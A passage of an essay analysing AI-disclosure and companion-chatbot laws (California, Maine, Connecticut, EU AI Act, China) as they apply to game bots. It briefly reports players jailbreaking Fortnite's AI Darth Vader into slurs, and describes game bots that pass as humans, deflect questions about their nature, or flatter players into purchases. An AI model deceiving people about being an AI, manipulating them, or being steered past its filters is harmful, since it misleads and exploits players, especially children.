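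According to Perkins Coie's *Do You Have to Disclose When Your Users Are Interacting* (2024), the state attorney general can seek fines of up to $2,500 per violation. If each deceived player counted as one violation, a bot that fooled 10,000 people could cost its studio $25 million. The law does not expressly let customers sue, but some have tried. Users of the weight-loss app Noom complained in 2022 that their "human coaches" were bots, and the case ended in a settlement valued at $56 million. Because the users also had other complaints and the parties settled, it is hard to tell from the case how a court would interpret the bot law.

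In 2025 California legislators considered a much broader rule, AB 410. It would have required a bot to disclose itself when it first communicated with somebody, whatever its purpose, and to answer truthfully when asked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) sets out an amendment limiting the bill to bots that people could reasonably mistake for humans, and says this would exempt "cartoon characters in video games". That example works for a single-player game, but in Fortnite people also play as cartoon characters, so a character's appearance doesn't show whether a person controls it. The amended bill might still have covered a Fortnite bot that talked, but it might not have covered one that only shot at people, because shooting might not count as communicating. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, as the California Legislature's *CA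 AB410* (2025) records.

### Maine's law and other rules for sellers

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) bars a business from using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" to deal with a consumer in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think they are dealing with a human, unless it clearly tells them they are not. The law has no intent requirement. Nobody has to prove that the bot misled or harmed a consumer, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026).

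In Maine, Marcus would need a notice even if everything it said about the cloak was true. It is less clear whether the seat-filling bot would need one. "Any other computer technology" could include a bot that never speaks, but the law covers only trade and commerce with a consumer. A match with an entry fee would presumably count as trade and commerce, but a free match in a game that also sells costumes might not, since the bot plays no part in the sale.

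DLA Piper also describes laws in New Jersey and Utah. The table shows how all four states' rules would apply to the two bots. The last two columns are an interpretation of the laws' wording, not court decisions.

| State | When the seller must disclose | Marcus, selling a cloak | Silent bot in a free match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | When using a bot with intent to mislead and deceive, to bring about a sale | Yes, if someone can prove the intent | Almost certainly not |
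| Maine | When a reasonable consumer could take the technology for a human | Yes | Unclear |
| New Jersey | At the start, when a bot sells or advertises merchandise or real estate | Yes, if a virtual cloak is merchandise | No |
| Utah | When a consumer asks, if generative AI is dealing with them in a transaction | Only if she asks | No |

Utah has a stricter rule for regulated professions, which would matter only if a character gave something like medical advice. For ordinary sales, Utah's approach resembles Gausen and colleagues' proposal that a character answer truthfully when asked whether it is an AI. That does little for a player who enjoys Marcus's compliments and has no reason to ask.

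Maine's test seems better suited to games than California's. Players can observe how a character looks and talks but not the studio's instructions to it, so a rule based on how the character appears is easier to enforce than one based on what the studio intended. Under Maine's test, an honest studio can break the law by making a character more convincing than it meant to, although a label would solve that problem.

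### The free-speech objection

Lamo and Calo (2019) argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* that a law requiring every bot to disclose that it is a bot would conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the US government. They regard a bot's messages as speech that somebody has chosen to produce, so a disclosure law compels that person to say something they would rather leave out, even though it is true. Courts allow such requirements fairly readily for commercial products, as with nutrition labels. In other cases, the government usually needs a significant reason and a law tailored narrowly to it.

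Preventing fraud is a good reason to label bots that sell things, and protecting elections may justify labeling bots that campaign. Lamo and Calo doubt that any reason covers all bots. Some artists run accounts whose appeal depends on readers wondering whether a person is writing, and a label would spoil the work. Researchers sometimes need ambiguity too, as when one political scientist used bots posing as black and white men to test whose rebukes reduced racist abuse on Twitter.

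The Supreme Court has recognised video games as protected speech. Labelling every AI would defeat the purpose of some games, such as the classroom game in *Detecting AI Impostors*, whose players know that they are meant to find the AIs. A disclosure law could exempt games that tell players this, while still requiring ordinary shooters to disclose their bots.

Lamo and Calo's other main worry is anonymity. If a politician accuses an anonymous critic of being an illegal, unlabelled bot, the critic may be unable to prove otherwise without revealing who they are. A platform might ban all bots to avoid such disputes. The Knight essay reports that early drafts of California's law would have made platforms decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove a suspected bot. Legislators dropped this provision, which was probably wise, because when bots are in the minority, most of the characters that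 players accuse may be human.

This worry is less serious when a studio labels its own bots than when players bring in their own agents, because studio labeling doesn't require any player to prove anything.

The Houston Law Review article *I Smell a Bot* concludes that California's narrow law would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Because the law requires intent, it exempts people whose bots cause confusion by accident. It also requires disclosing only that an account is a bot, not who runs it, and courts have upheld more intrusive disclosures about who pays for political advertisements. Opponents could cite a case about charity fundraisers, in which the Supreme Court applied its strictest test to a compelled statement even though money was involved. The article argues that this statement was more of a burden than disclosing that an account is a bot.

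Lamo and Calo accept narrow rules for commercial bots, so the disagreement is about rules for all bots. But even with narrow rules, it can be unclear which bots are covered. In Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they’re not human*, Calo asks how anyone can tell whether a bot that produces unpredictable text is proposing a sale, and whether that uncertainty will make people afraid to run one.

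The California Assembly committee defended the broader AB 410 by arguing that a bot could still talk about anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot, and that people have an important interest in knowing this whenever they could reasonably mistake it for a person. The committee also suggested that generative AI weakens the connection between a bot's words and any human speaker, which might weaken the constitutional protection of those words. This suggestion has an odd result for games, because the state would have a weaker case for labelling a scripted bot, whose lines a writer chose, than for labelling a character that composes its own lines, even if players mistook both for people.

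### Companion-chatbot laws

A newer group of laws covers relationships with AI, whether or not anything is for sale. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, passed in 2025, applies to AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over repeated interactions. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system only has to be capable of meeting those needs, even if nobody designed it to. An AI-controlled character that fights beside a player for 40 hours and remembers her choices could therefore qualify.

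According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, operators in California must clearly disclose that a chatbot is AI when a reasonable person could believe they were talking to a human. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors, and maintain procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) warns operators about civil claims and potentially steep damages, so a studio would have to consider lawsuits from players as well as enforcement by the state.

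Connecticut's governor signed Public Act 26-15 on May 27, 2026. Its rules on AI companions take effect on January 1, 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026). The act's definition, as quoted by Irvin and colleagues, resembles California's but doesn't require the AI to be able to meet social needs. An AI qualifies if it can converse in an adaptive, human-like way and sustain a relationship.

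Connecticut also requires notice only when a reasonable person would believe they were interacting with a human. An operator can either keep a written notice on the screen throughout or notify the user at the start of each 24-hour period and then every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. Under the second option, an adult who talked to a character from 7 p.m. to midnight would see notices at 7 and 10.

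Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the AI from claiming to be human or contradicting the notice. This requirement matters in games because a persona can make a model less likely to disclose that it is an AI, as Gausen and colleagues found. A studio that put "AI" above Marcus's head but let the character tell players that the tag was a joke would not comply.

The act also requires an operator that knows or has reason to believe a user is under 18 to try to prevent the AI from using manipulative techniques to extend the conversation. These include excessive praise, discouraging breaks, and asking for purchases or gifts to maintain the "relationship". Flattering a child into buying a cloak could therefore break the law even if Marcus has given the notice, though the same approach might be allowed with an adult. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules.

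### Testing the game exception on Darth Vader

Connecticut exempts a chatbot from all of its companion rules if the chatbot meets three conditions. It must be a feature of a video game, gaming system or gaming application. Its replies must be limited to subjects related to the game. It must also be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on other subjects unrelated to the game.

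Irvin and colleagues, of the law firm Reed Smith, test these conditions on the Darth Vader that Epic put into Fortnite in May 2025. Vader was both a boss to fight and a companion who could join a player's squad. Players spoke to him through their microphones, and Google's Gemini model and ElevenLabs' voice technology produced his answers. Epic didn't hide the AI. Irvin and colleagues cite a May 16 Hollywood Reporter article with a headline about Disney and Epic using AI to bring James Earl Jones's Vader voice to Fortnite.

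Almost immediately, players got Vader to break character and use profanity, insults and racial slurs. Because the model generated each reply in response to what players said, a player could keep trying different approaches until one worked. This happened before Connecticut passed its act, but it shows how the exception might apply to a similar character now.

Vader seems to meet the first condition because he exists inside the game, as a boss and squadmate. Irvin and colleagues worry that a regulator might treat Gemini as an outside service and Vader as only a gateway to it. That reading seems strained, because studios build many ordinary features with other companies' technology. The regulator would have a better case if players could also call Vader from a separate phone app, and Irvin and colleagues sensibly advise studios not to offer one.

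The second condition is harder to meet. Advice about where to find a weapon is plainly related to Fortnite, and stories about the Death Star probably are too, since Vader tells them as a character in the game. Help with algebra homework is unrelated to the game. A studio can instruct a model to refuse such requests, but the players who got Vader to swear would try to get around the refusal.

The third condition is stricter still. Swearing alone doesn't violate it, because profanity and slurs aren't necessarily about mental health, self-harm or sex. But if players could get past the filter on slurs, they might also get past one on self-harm, and the exception applies only if the chatbot "cannot" discuss that subject. Elsewhere the act requires only "reasonable measures" to stop a companion from claiming to be human, so "cannot" looks deliberate. Taken literally, it might exclude every character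 that runs on a large language model, since no studio can guarantee that players will never get around its filters. The exception would then have almost no effect, so a court might accept strong filters and thorough testing instead.

The second and third conditions can also conflict. *That Dragon, Cancer* is a game in which two parents retell their young son's illness. If a studio gave a game like it a talking character, conversations about grief would be about the game, but the character could still lose its exemption because grief is hard to separate from mental health. Irvin and colleagues, who advise the industry, say such rules would discourage experiments, particularly by small studios that can't afford a compliance team. A small studio could avoid the problem by writing the dialogue in advance, but their example shows that a list of banned subjects fits some serious games badly.

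Even without the exception, Vader would count as a companion only if he could sustain a relationship over repeated interactions, which depends partly on whether he remembered players. Even then, Epic might not have to notify players, since few people would think that Darth Vader was another human in their squad. Epic would still have to meet the safety rules and try to stop him from claiming to be human.

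That last rule is awkward for Vader, who in the films is a man inside a machine. A filter that applied it literally might stop him from mentioning his past. Gausen and colleagues' distinction between identity and role would solve this. Vader could say that he was once a Jedi, but if a player sincerely asked, he would have to say that no person was speaking.

### An AI bartender in a shared tavern

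Suppose the AI bartender that Irvin and colleagues describe works in the tavern that Ines and Paul visit, where it remembers its regulars and greets them by name. The bartender is a feature of the game, as Vader is, but its job is mostly to listen, so conversation unrelated to the game is likely even if nobody tries to trick it.

Ines tells an AI-controlled bartender about her divorce. If the bartender pours her an ale and changes the subject to the goblin war, it probably stays within the exception for games. If it asks how she is sleeping and remembers her answer the next week, it is behaving much like the companions that legislators were worried about. This seems a reasonable place to draw the line, although Ines may not find the change of subject helpful.

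This distinction works less well in an emergency. If a customer says she wants to hurt herself, Connecticut requires a regulated companion to refer her to help, such as the 988 suicide hotline. It doesn't require this of an exempt character, which would lose its exemption if its studio taught it to respond with a caring conversation about self-harm. The studio could choose to offer help without losing the exemption by having the game detect the remark and display a fixed message with the hotline's number, separately from the bartender's speech.

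The exception's main weakness for multiplayer games is that it also removes the duty to disclose. The subjects a character can discuss have little to do with whether people will mistake it for a human player. Bots in Marvel Rivals ask for healing and point out enemies. A language model limited to messages like those would fit the exception almost perfectly and still pass for a human teammate. A talking dragon that discussed loneliness could lose the exception, though nobody would mistake it for a person. Limiting subject matter makes sense for preventing emotional dependence, but Connecticut could have kept the notice requirement for any game character that people might reasonably believe is human.

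If the bartender does need a notice, the timed version works poorly in a tavern. Legislators seem to have pictured one person talking to one chatbot, but here the studio would have to track each customer's time separately, and people who only listened might never get a notice. A permanent tag above the bartender's head would avoid both problems and meet the requirement for a continuous written notice.

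Unlike the bartender, the traveller by the fire is run by an outside company. A visiting sales agent is hard to call a feature of the game, so the traveller probably fails the first condition whatever it talks about. If it could sustain a relationship with Ines, its company would have to follow the companion rules.

### Different rules in the same tavern

Irvin and colleagues counted twelve states with laws on AI companions or similar chatbots in July 2026. A thirteenth, Hawaii, had passed a bill that was waiting for the governor's signature. California, Idaho, Oregon and Washington have exceptions for games similar to Connecticut's. California's exception was a late concession. According to a California Legislature analysis, some supporters abandoned the bill because of a set of amendments that included the exception.

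New York and Nebraska have no game exception. Their laws still don't cover every shopkeeper, since a character that only offers a menu of items is not holding a human-like conversation. But a bartender character that is exempt in Connecticut because it talks only about the game could need to comply in New York if it met that state's definition of a companion. Players from both states may meet the same character. The studio could show the notice only to players in New York, but showing it to everyone would be simpler, so the stricter state's law may end up determining what all players see.

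Federal action could reduce these differences. An executive order of December 2025 calls for a review of state AI laws, with child-safety protections among the few exceptions. The rules for minors in companion laws seem to fit that exception better than a notice for adults does. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

If Congress did override the states' AI laws, the general federal ban on deceptive business practices would remain. DLA Piper explains that this ban often requires a company to disclose a chatbot if customers wouldn't expect it and its presence is likely to affect their choices. Perkins Coie applies the ban to bots in general, and says that a gaming platform that advertises player-to-player matches, for example, is at particular risk. The ban may be more useful than any of the newer chatbot laws against a silent bot that fills a player's seat, because it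 applies whether or not the bot can talk. It would be harder to use against Fortnite, because Epic announced the bots and many players now expect them.

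## The European Union's duty to tell people they face an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, regardless of the product or topic involved, unless this is obvious. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. It covers many game characters that American state laws do not, probably including some that never speak, but it excludes bots too simple to count as AI.

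The article is brief, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, wrote guidelines to explain it. Its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) came out on May 8 and was open for comments until June 3. The Commission approved the final content on July 20, but under its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. The adopted *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) were available in 23 languages by November 5. Studios may therefore have had to follow the rule for up to three months before the guidelines took effect.

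### Who has to tell players, and when

The duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. The final guidelines, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), count a company as a provider if it builds a chatbot for its own use. A studio that releases a talking character in its own game seems to fit too. Epic would then be the provider of its Darth Vader, even though Google supplied the language model.

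Ewa Lejman, a lawyer at WH Partners who advises games companies, gives a slightly different account, in which the duty formally rests with the AI system's provider but the studio that builds a supplier's model into its game usually carries it out. She advises studios to specify in the licence agreement who is liable for labelling. Either way, players will mostly depend on the studio for the notice.

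Providers outside the EU must comply if they offer their systems there, even for free. Hobbyists may have to comply too, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes only from the duties of deployers, and Article 50(1) is a duty of providers. Someone who builds a conversational bot for Second Life and runs it under their own name might therefore have to make sure other residents are told it is an AI. A player who only switches on an agent bought from a company would not, because the company must build the agent to disclose that it is an AI.

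People must get the information no later than their first interaction with the system, and the Commission applies this to each person separately. In the tavern, the talkative traveller's notice to Ines would not cover Paul. He would need his own when he joined the conversation, but apparently not while he was only listening, because Article 50(1) protects people who interact with the AI.

Authorities can fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The maximum fine would be €60 million for a publisher with a turnover of €2 billion and €60,000 for a studio with a turnover of €2 million. Older games get no extra time to tell players about their AI characters. The Act's extension for existing systems, until December 2, 2026, covers only the separate duty to put machine-readable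 marks in AI-generated content.

Research laboratories can probably keep testing hidden bots. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, and the Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like Cicero's might qualify, subject to the usual ethical standards. A studio that secretly tested its next commercial bot on players probably wouldn't, because the exemption for pre-release testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

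### Whether shooting counts as interacting

Article 50(1) applies only if a character is an AI system intended to interact directly with people rather than with other software.

The most important of these conditions for games is the intention to interact. The European Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange of information or actions that has a "genuine conversational or responsive character". People's input can be a physical action, and so can the system's response. On this reading, a bot that takes cover and fires back when a player shoots at it is interacting, even if it says nothing. California's failed AB 410 might not have covered such a bot, because the bill depended on communication.

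A studio could still argue for a narrower reading. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, describes direct interaction as the AI itself communicating with the person, and contrasts a two-way exchange with "providing automated responses". The studio could add that the rule exists to help people decide how far to trust an AI, and that players don't need to trust an enemy who is shooting at them. The guidelines' fuller wording favours the broader reading. A bot teammate that asks for healing and responds to what players do would probably be covered under either reading.

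The requirement of direct interaction excludes AI that only helps a human communicate, such as a translation tool. Suppose Ines moves her character while a language model writes the character's chat messages. Under the guidelines, those messages need a notice unless she properly reviews them and sends them herself; having the chance to step in isn't enough. Her movements need no notice, which supports labelling the messages instead of the whole character.

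### Notices that work and notices that don't

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* confirms that providers can choose how to inform people. A label, a spoken greeting or an icon with an explanation might be enough. But the Commission lists several methods that are insufficient on their own, and games already use some of them.

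The final guidelines reject notices that appear only in terms and conditions or other documents. Epic's two blog posts about Fortnite's bots seem no better. The guidelines also reject general statements such as "Services on this website use AI", an example the May draft did not list. A lobby screen warning that "bots may appear" has much the same problem.

Machine-readable marks also aren't enough if people can't perceive them. That looks like a problem for AI characters in Second Life that are identified as bots only by a marker that residents' scripts can read. A tag reading "assistant" is too ambiguous, and "this system uses LLMs" describes the technology without telling people they aren't dealing with a human. Roblox's sample notice avoids all these problems.

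A studio could list its bots after the match, but for bots that fall under Article 50(1), that would be too late to meet the deadline.

One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, such as long conversations in immersive or sensitive settings, or when people may become emotionally attached to the AI. Ines would probably need reminders if an AI bartender asked her about her divorce every week. Connecticut sets fixed intervals for reminders, but the Commission leaves the timing to the provider.

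The rule about direct questions became stricter between the two versions. In May the Commission only "encouraged" providers to make an AI disclose itself when someone asked what it was. Under the final text, providers must ensure that it does so, both when someone asks and when the conversation suggests that a person is confused. The character in Second Life that answered Chaser Zaks's question by saying it was busy with someone else would not meet this standard.

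The final guidelines require more disclosure from AI agents, which must reveal both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The May draft did not require this. The traveller by the fire would have to tell Ines which company sent it to praise the horse. An agent looking after Ines's character would have to disclose that it was playing for her, and a tag linking the agent to its owner could do this. The Commission doesn't explain whether a username would be enough, which matters to players who don't want strangers to know their real names.

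This duty may also be open to challenge. Article 50(1) requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and naming the person behind it goes further. The Commission justifies this by the need to know who gave the agent its authority and who is accountable for what it does. Those are good reasons to name the person, but a court might decide that legislators would have had to put that requirement in the law themselves.

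### How the exception for obvious AI became narrower

A provider does not have to give notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they were interacting with an AI. To rely on this exception, the provider must first consider who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience. It must then consider how much an average member of that audience would notice, and whether the AI would be obvious to that person.

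In its May draft, the European Commission (2026) listed interactions with "AI-enabled Non-Playable Characters (NPCs) in a videogame" as an example of obvious AI, with no further conditions. A studio might have argued that its hidden match bots were also non-playable characters and so needed no label.

The final text limits the example to single-player games. The nature of the game must make it clear that no other person can take part and interact with the player, and it must also be obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones, that the character is an AI. This limit is sensible because a character in a game that nobody else can enter can't be another player, however human it sounds. When other people can enter, the way a character speaks isn't enough to show whether a person controls it.

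The Commission also made the general test stricter, so the exception now covers only cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average person in the likely audience. People who know that AI systems exist may still fail to recognise one when they meet it. This answers Papaya's argument that players in its tournaments expect bots anyway. In the detection experiments, people often misjudged individual characters even when they knew that bots were present, which supports the Commission's view.

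Multiplayer characters can still qualify in principle, because the single-player game is only an example. It may be obvious enough that a dragon guarding the same cave for every visitor is AI-controlled. But the studio has to demonstrate this, and adding a short label will often be easier. Rauer, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, said the May draft's explanation of obviousness would be of limited practical use to non-specialists. The final version is longer but gives studios a clearer answer about multiplayer games.

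### The games industry's objections

Video Games Europe, the industry's trade association, had welcomed the example about NPCs in its response to the 2026 consultation, but it wanted the Commission to exclude AI-enabled games from Article 50 altogether. The Commission had once given such games as an example of AI with minimal or no risk, and the association thought new duties to inform players contradicted this.

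Its main argument was that fiction deceives nobody, because players know that a game's world, characters and dialogue are made up, even when they look realistic. This is persuasive for scenery, since a player who sees an AI-generated castle doesn't come away with a false belief about a real one. But a player who knows that a knight is fictional may still not know whether a person is controlling him. Most of the association's examples concern images, such as racing circuits and footballers, and the response doesn't discuss bots that pass for players.

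The association also warned that players would stop noticing labels that kept appearing, and that the labels would spoil the game. It proposed putting any necessary information in places such as the terms of service, the credits, the settings menu or the shop page. There is a real risk that players would ignore repeated labels, but many would never see the information in the places the association proposed.

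The Commission conceded part of this. It added the word "proportionate" to the guidelines' stated aims, as the association had asked, and it advises providers to avoid notices that people learn to ignore. One notice is normally enough, so a studio doesn't have to interrupt every conversation. But the Commission did not exempt games or accept notices given only in the terms of service, and it narrowed the one example the association had liked.

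Studios got more of what they wanted on AI-generated content, which other parts of Article 50 cover. Content that a game generates live and doesn't store may go without a machine-readable mark if marking isn't technically feasible and players know that AI made it. Fictitious forests and castles don't count as deepfakes. A cloned voice for a fictional character doesn't either, provided nobody is deceived about who is speaking, and Fortnite's Darth Vader seems to be such a case. These rules don't remove the duty to tell players that they are interacting with an AI.

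### Virtual reality and children

In both versions of the guidelines, the Commission says that AI in virtual reality is not obvious if it has a realistic avatar or a human-sounding voice. The Commission gives particular weight to children, older people and people with disabilities, who may find it hard to tell such an AI from a human.

Video Games Europe found this hard to reconcile with the May example about NPCs. It argued that putting on and adjusting a headset should be enough for users to know that they are entering a synthetic medium. Wearing a headset does make users aware that the room isn't real, but they still can't tell whether the others in it are real people. That matters in a social world such as VRChat, whose purpose depends on real people controlling many of the synthetic bodies. The Commission didn't accept the argument.

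Its example mentions only realistic avatars, which could mislead a studio into thinking that cartoonish ones need no notice. The general test should still require a notice where human players also appear as, for example, cartoon foxes, because a fox run by an AI looks just like one of them.

The exception is harder to use in any kind of game that children play. The European Commission expects an average member of an audience that includes minors to be less observant. It adds that a provider can't rely on the exception if vulnerable members of the public can use the system and would find it less obvious that they are dealing with an AI. Notices that children may see must also be easy for them to understand. A seven-year-old might not understand a small "AI" icon, for example, and might do better with "This is a computer, not a person."

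A studio could use a talking character without a label in a single-player game for adults but need to label the same character in a multiplayer game popular with children. Lejman considers this the most practical consequence of the rule for the industry. She recommends that studios first consider who plays the game and in which mode, and check whether those players might mistake the character for another player.

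This approach is in some tension with the Act, which refers to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission's example of an exempt game requires the AI to be obvious to everyone, including vulnerable people. A studio with a mostly adult audience could argue that the Commission has replaced a standard based on the average player with one based on the least experienced player. That argument would be weaker for Fortnite or Roblox, where children are a large and expected part of the audience.

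### Three characters put to the test

The table applies the rule to a bot that fills a player slot in a match, a shopkeeper in an online world, and a bot that follows a script. Its answers are interpretations of the Act and guidelines, not court decisions.

| Question | Match bot with a trained model and a human-looking name | Language-model shopkeeper tagged "AI" | Match bot with a simple hand-written script |
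| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Does it interact directly with people? | Probably, through its actions | Yes | Probably, through its actions |
| Is its nature obvious without a label? | No | Perhaps, but the studio would have to show it | No |
| What does Article 50(1) require? | A notice by the first encounter | The tag, and an honest answer when asked | Probably nothing |

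The third question is easy to answer for the match bot. Its name appears among those of human players and looks like theirs, so there is plenty of doubt about what the bot is. The studio could hardly rely on the exception even if every player knew that the game used bots. Its best defence would be to read "interact" narrowly, so that a bot that only fights falls outside the rule.

If that defence failed, the studio would have to tell players about the bot without making it an easy target. A tag that appeared only when a player and a bot first exchanged fire would reveal less than one visible across the map, and might still meet the deadline. A regulator could argue that the interaction began earlier, when the bot saw the player and changed direction. A cautious studio would show the tag as soon as the bot was close enough to react.

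The shopkeeper is a simpler case because its tag already provides the notice, so the studio doesn't need to prove that the character was obviously an AI. A tag reading only "Shopkeeper" would be riskier, since people can play shopkeepers in online worlds. "NPC" would be clear to experienced players but not necessarily to a child or a first-time visitor. Unlike Connecticut's law, Article 50(1) has no exception for characters that talk only about the game, so a shopkeeper that discusses only its goods must still be identifiable as an AI.

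Scripted bots may fall outside the duty because they may not count as AI systems. The Act's definition requires an AI system to infer from its input how to produce its output, and the Commission excludes simple automation such as rule-based quick replies. The decision trees behind the Playerbots in World of Warcraft look more like that kind of automation than like a trained model. Other bots will be harder to classify, such as those that search through many possible moves before choosing one.

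A studio could avoid Article 50(1) by replacing a trained model with a script good enough to fool people. The rule therefore misses some of the deception that players complain about, because it depends on the technology behind the character as well as on what players believe.

### Consumer law and bots that are not AI

European consumer law can fill some of this gap, because it doesn't depend on whether a bot is an AI system. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits companies from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, by statement or omission. The Consumer Rights Directive requires companies to give clear information about those characteristics before a consumer is bound by a contract. The European Commission notes that these duties apply even when an AI is obvious enough to need no notice under Article 50(1).

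The guidelines don't discuss how these laws apply to bots in multiplayer matches, so the answer depends largely on whether human opponents are a main characteristic of the game. In a cash tournament they surely are. Papaya's bots were little more than scores and might not have counted as interactive AI systems, but a European version of its tournaments, with the same denials, would be an obvious target for consumer law. The case is less clear for a free-to-play shooter, whose players may care more about the gameplay than about whether their opponents are human.

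Hidden AI bots could also be unfair competition under sections 3(1) and 5a(1) of Germany's Act against Unfair Competition, according to the firm Härting. If the firm is right, competitors could seek an injunction under section 8 and damages under section 9. Härting advises studios to label generative AI that makes a game seem busier than it is. Its analysis concerns generative AI, but the argument should also apply to scripted bots, which can create the same false impression.

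As in Skillz's case against Papaya, the remedy may do more for a competitor than for the players. Consumer law may also require less than a label on each bot. If the main concern is what people knew before they paid or signed up, a prominent statement that matches contain many bots could be enough. Article 50(1) requires information at the moment of contact, but only for AI. A player facing a scripted bot may therefore have a right to know that the game contains bots, but not that this opponent is one.

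Telling players about a bot also doesn't make everything it does lawful. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulation to distort people's behaviour significantly and cause significant harm. Lejman reports that the Commission's examples of prohibited practices include AI-generated NPCs designed to push players into spending more. Labelling Marcus, the friendly swordsman, as an AI would be no defence if he wore down lonely players until they spent money they couldn't afford. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

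### Enforcement

The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A studio could therefore contest the Commission's most expansive readings, such as the duty of agents to name the person they act for. But Lejman expects national authorities to rely on the guidelines in the meantime, so a studio that ignores them takes a risk even if it might eventually win in court.

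Those national authorities will do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission, its AI Office has a limited role, mainly for systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and for AI built into very large online platforms or search engines. A studio that rents its language model from another company will therefore usually answer to a national authority. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the rule can complain to a national authority.

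Denmark was not ready when the duty took effect. It had still not chosen its national supervisor on August 6, 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), so a Danish player with a complaint about a hidden bot had no national authority to send it to. No enforcement of Article 50(1) against a game appears to have become public by early December. No regulator or court has yet decided whether a silent bot in a shooter "interacts" with the people it shoots at.

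## Notice rules in China and South Korea

South Korea's official guidelines include a specific rule for games, under which a studio should identify a character as AI in its name or at the start of its first conversation with a player. China has two sets of rules that don't mention games but might cover the same character, one on AI-generated content and the other on AI that offers emotional companionship.

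### China's labels for AI-generated content

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with three other government bodies. The measures took effect on September 1, 2025, along with a national standard on how to label such content.

The Chinese text of the measures defines AI-generated content as text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information that AI produces. It distinguishes explicit labels, which users can clearly perceive, from implicit labels, which providers put in a file's data. An implicit label would do little to help a player, like Second Life's marker for bots, which residents can't see without a scanner.

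For text, a provider can put words or a symbol at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. It can instead put a prominent notice beside the text or elsewhere in the interface, according to the version of the rules in Zhejiang A&F University's *9 月起施行！网信办发布 AI 生成合成内容标识办法*. An "AI" tag next to each of a character's chat messages would seem to meet this rule.

For a virtual scene, the provider must show the label on the opening screen and may also show it while the scene is running. The label covers the scene, not the characters in it, so players could learn from it that AI generated a tavern but not which of the customers are bots. A tavern drawn by human artists also doesn't become an AI-generated scene just because it has an AI bartender.

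The duty to add explicit labels depends on China's earlier 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", the legal term for generating or altering content with AI. Article 17 requires labels on certain services if they might confuse or mislead the public, including conversation software that imitates a person. A talking character with an ordinary player's name fits that description fairly well. A silent match bot is harder to place because it produces only movements and shots, and the measures don't specify whether these count as "other information".

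### China's rules on human-like AI

On December 27, 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality, thinking and communication and interacts emotionally with people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that this definition could cover only AI companions or nearly all chatbots.

Five government departments issued the final rules on April 10, 2026, which took effect on July 15. Unlike the draft, the final rules cover only services that provide *continuous* emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. They exclude customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such interaction. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation.

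Games appear on neither list, so studios must judge for themselves whether a character provides continuous emotional support. A shopkeeper character who sells rope clearly does not, but a companion character who remembers a player's bad week and asks about it might.

A provider covered by the rules has several duties to inform users:

- It must label AI-generated content and take effective measures to tell users that they are dealing with an AI service, not a person.
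- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind them, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that the content comes from an AI.
- After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind them to watch how long they have been using the service.

The two-hour reminder only has to mention time, not that the character is an AI. The rules set no interval for repeating the AI notice to ordinary users, whereas Connecticut's timed notices are about the AI itself.

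The rules also limit what a character may do once it is labeled as an AI. It may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into irrational decisions that harm their interests. Marcus, the swordsman who praises a player and then sells her a cloak, could break these rules even if the game labels him as an AI.

The protections for children are much stricter. Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or similar intimate relationships. Other human-like services need a guardian's consent if the child is under 14. Providers must also identify users who are minors and switch them to a special mode, which must include options for time limits and regular reminders of reality, and let guardians block particular characters and limit spending.

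Many role-playing games let characters marry, and the rules don't make clear whether an AI character that marries a 16-year-old's character is a "virtual partner". A marriage that only gives both characters a combat bonus seems very different from one in which the AI character sends affectionate messages every night, but the rules contain no exception for fiction.

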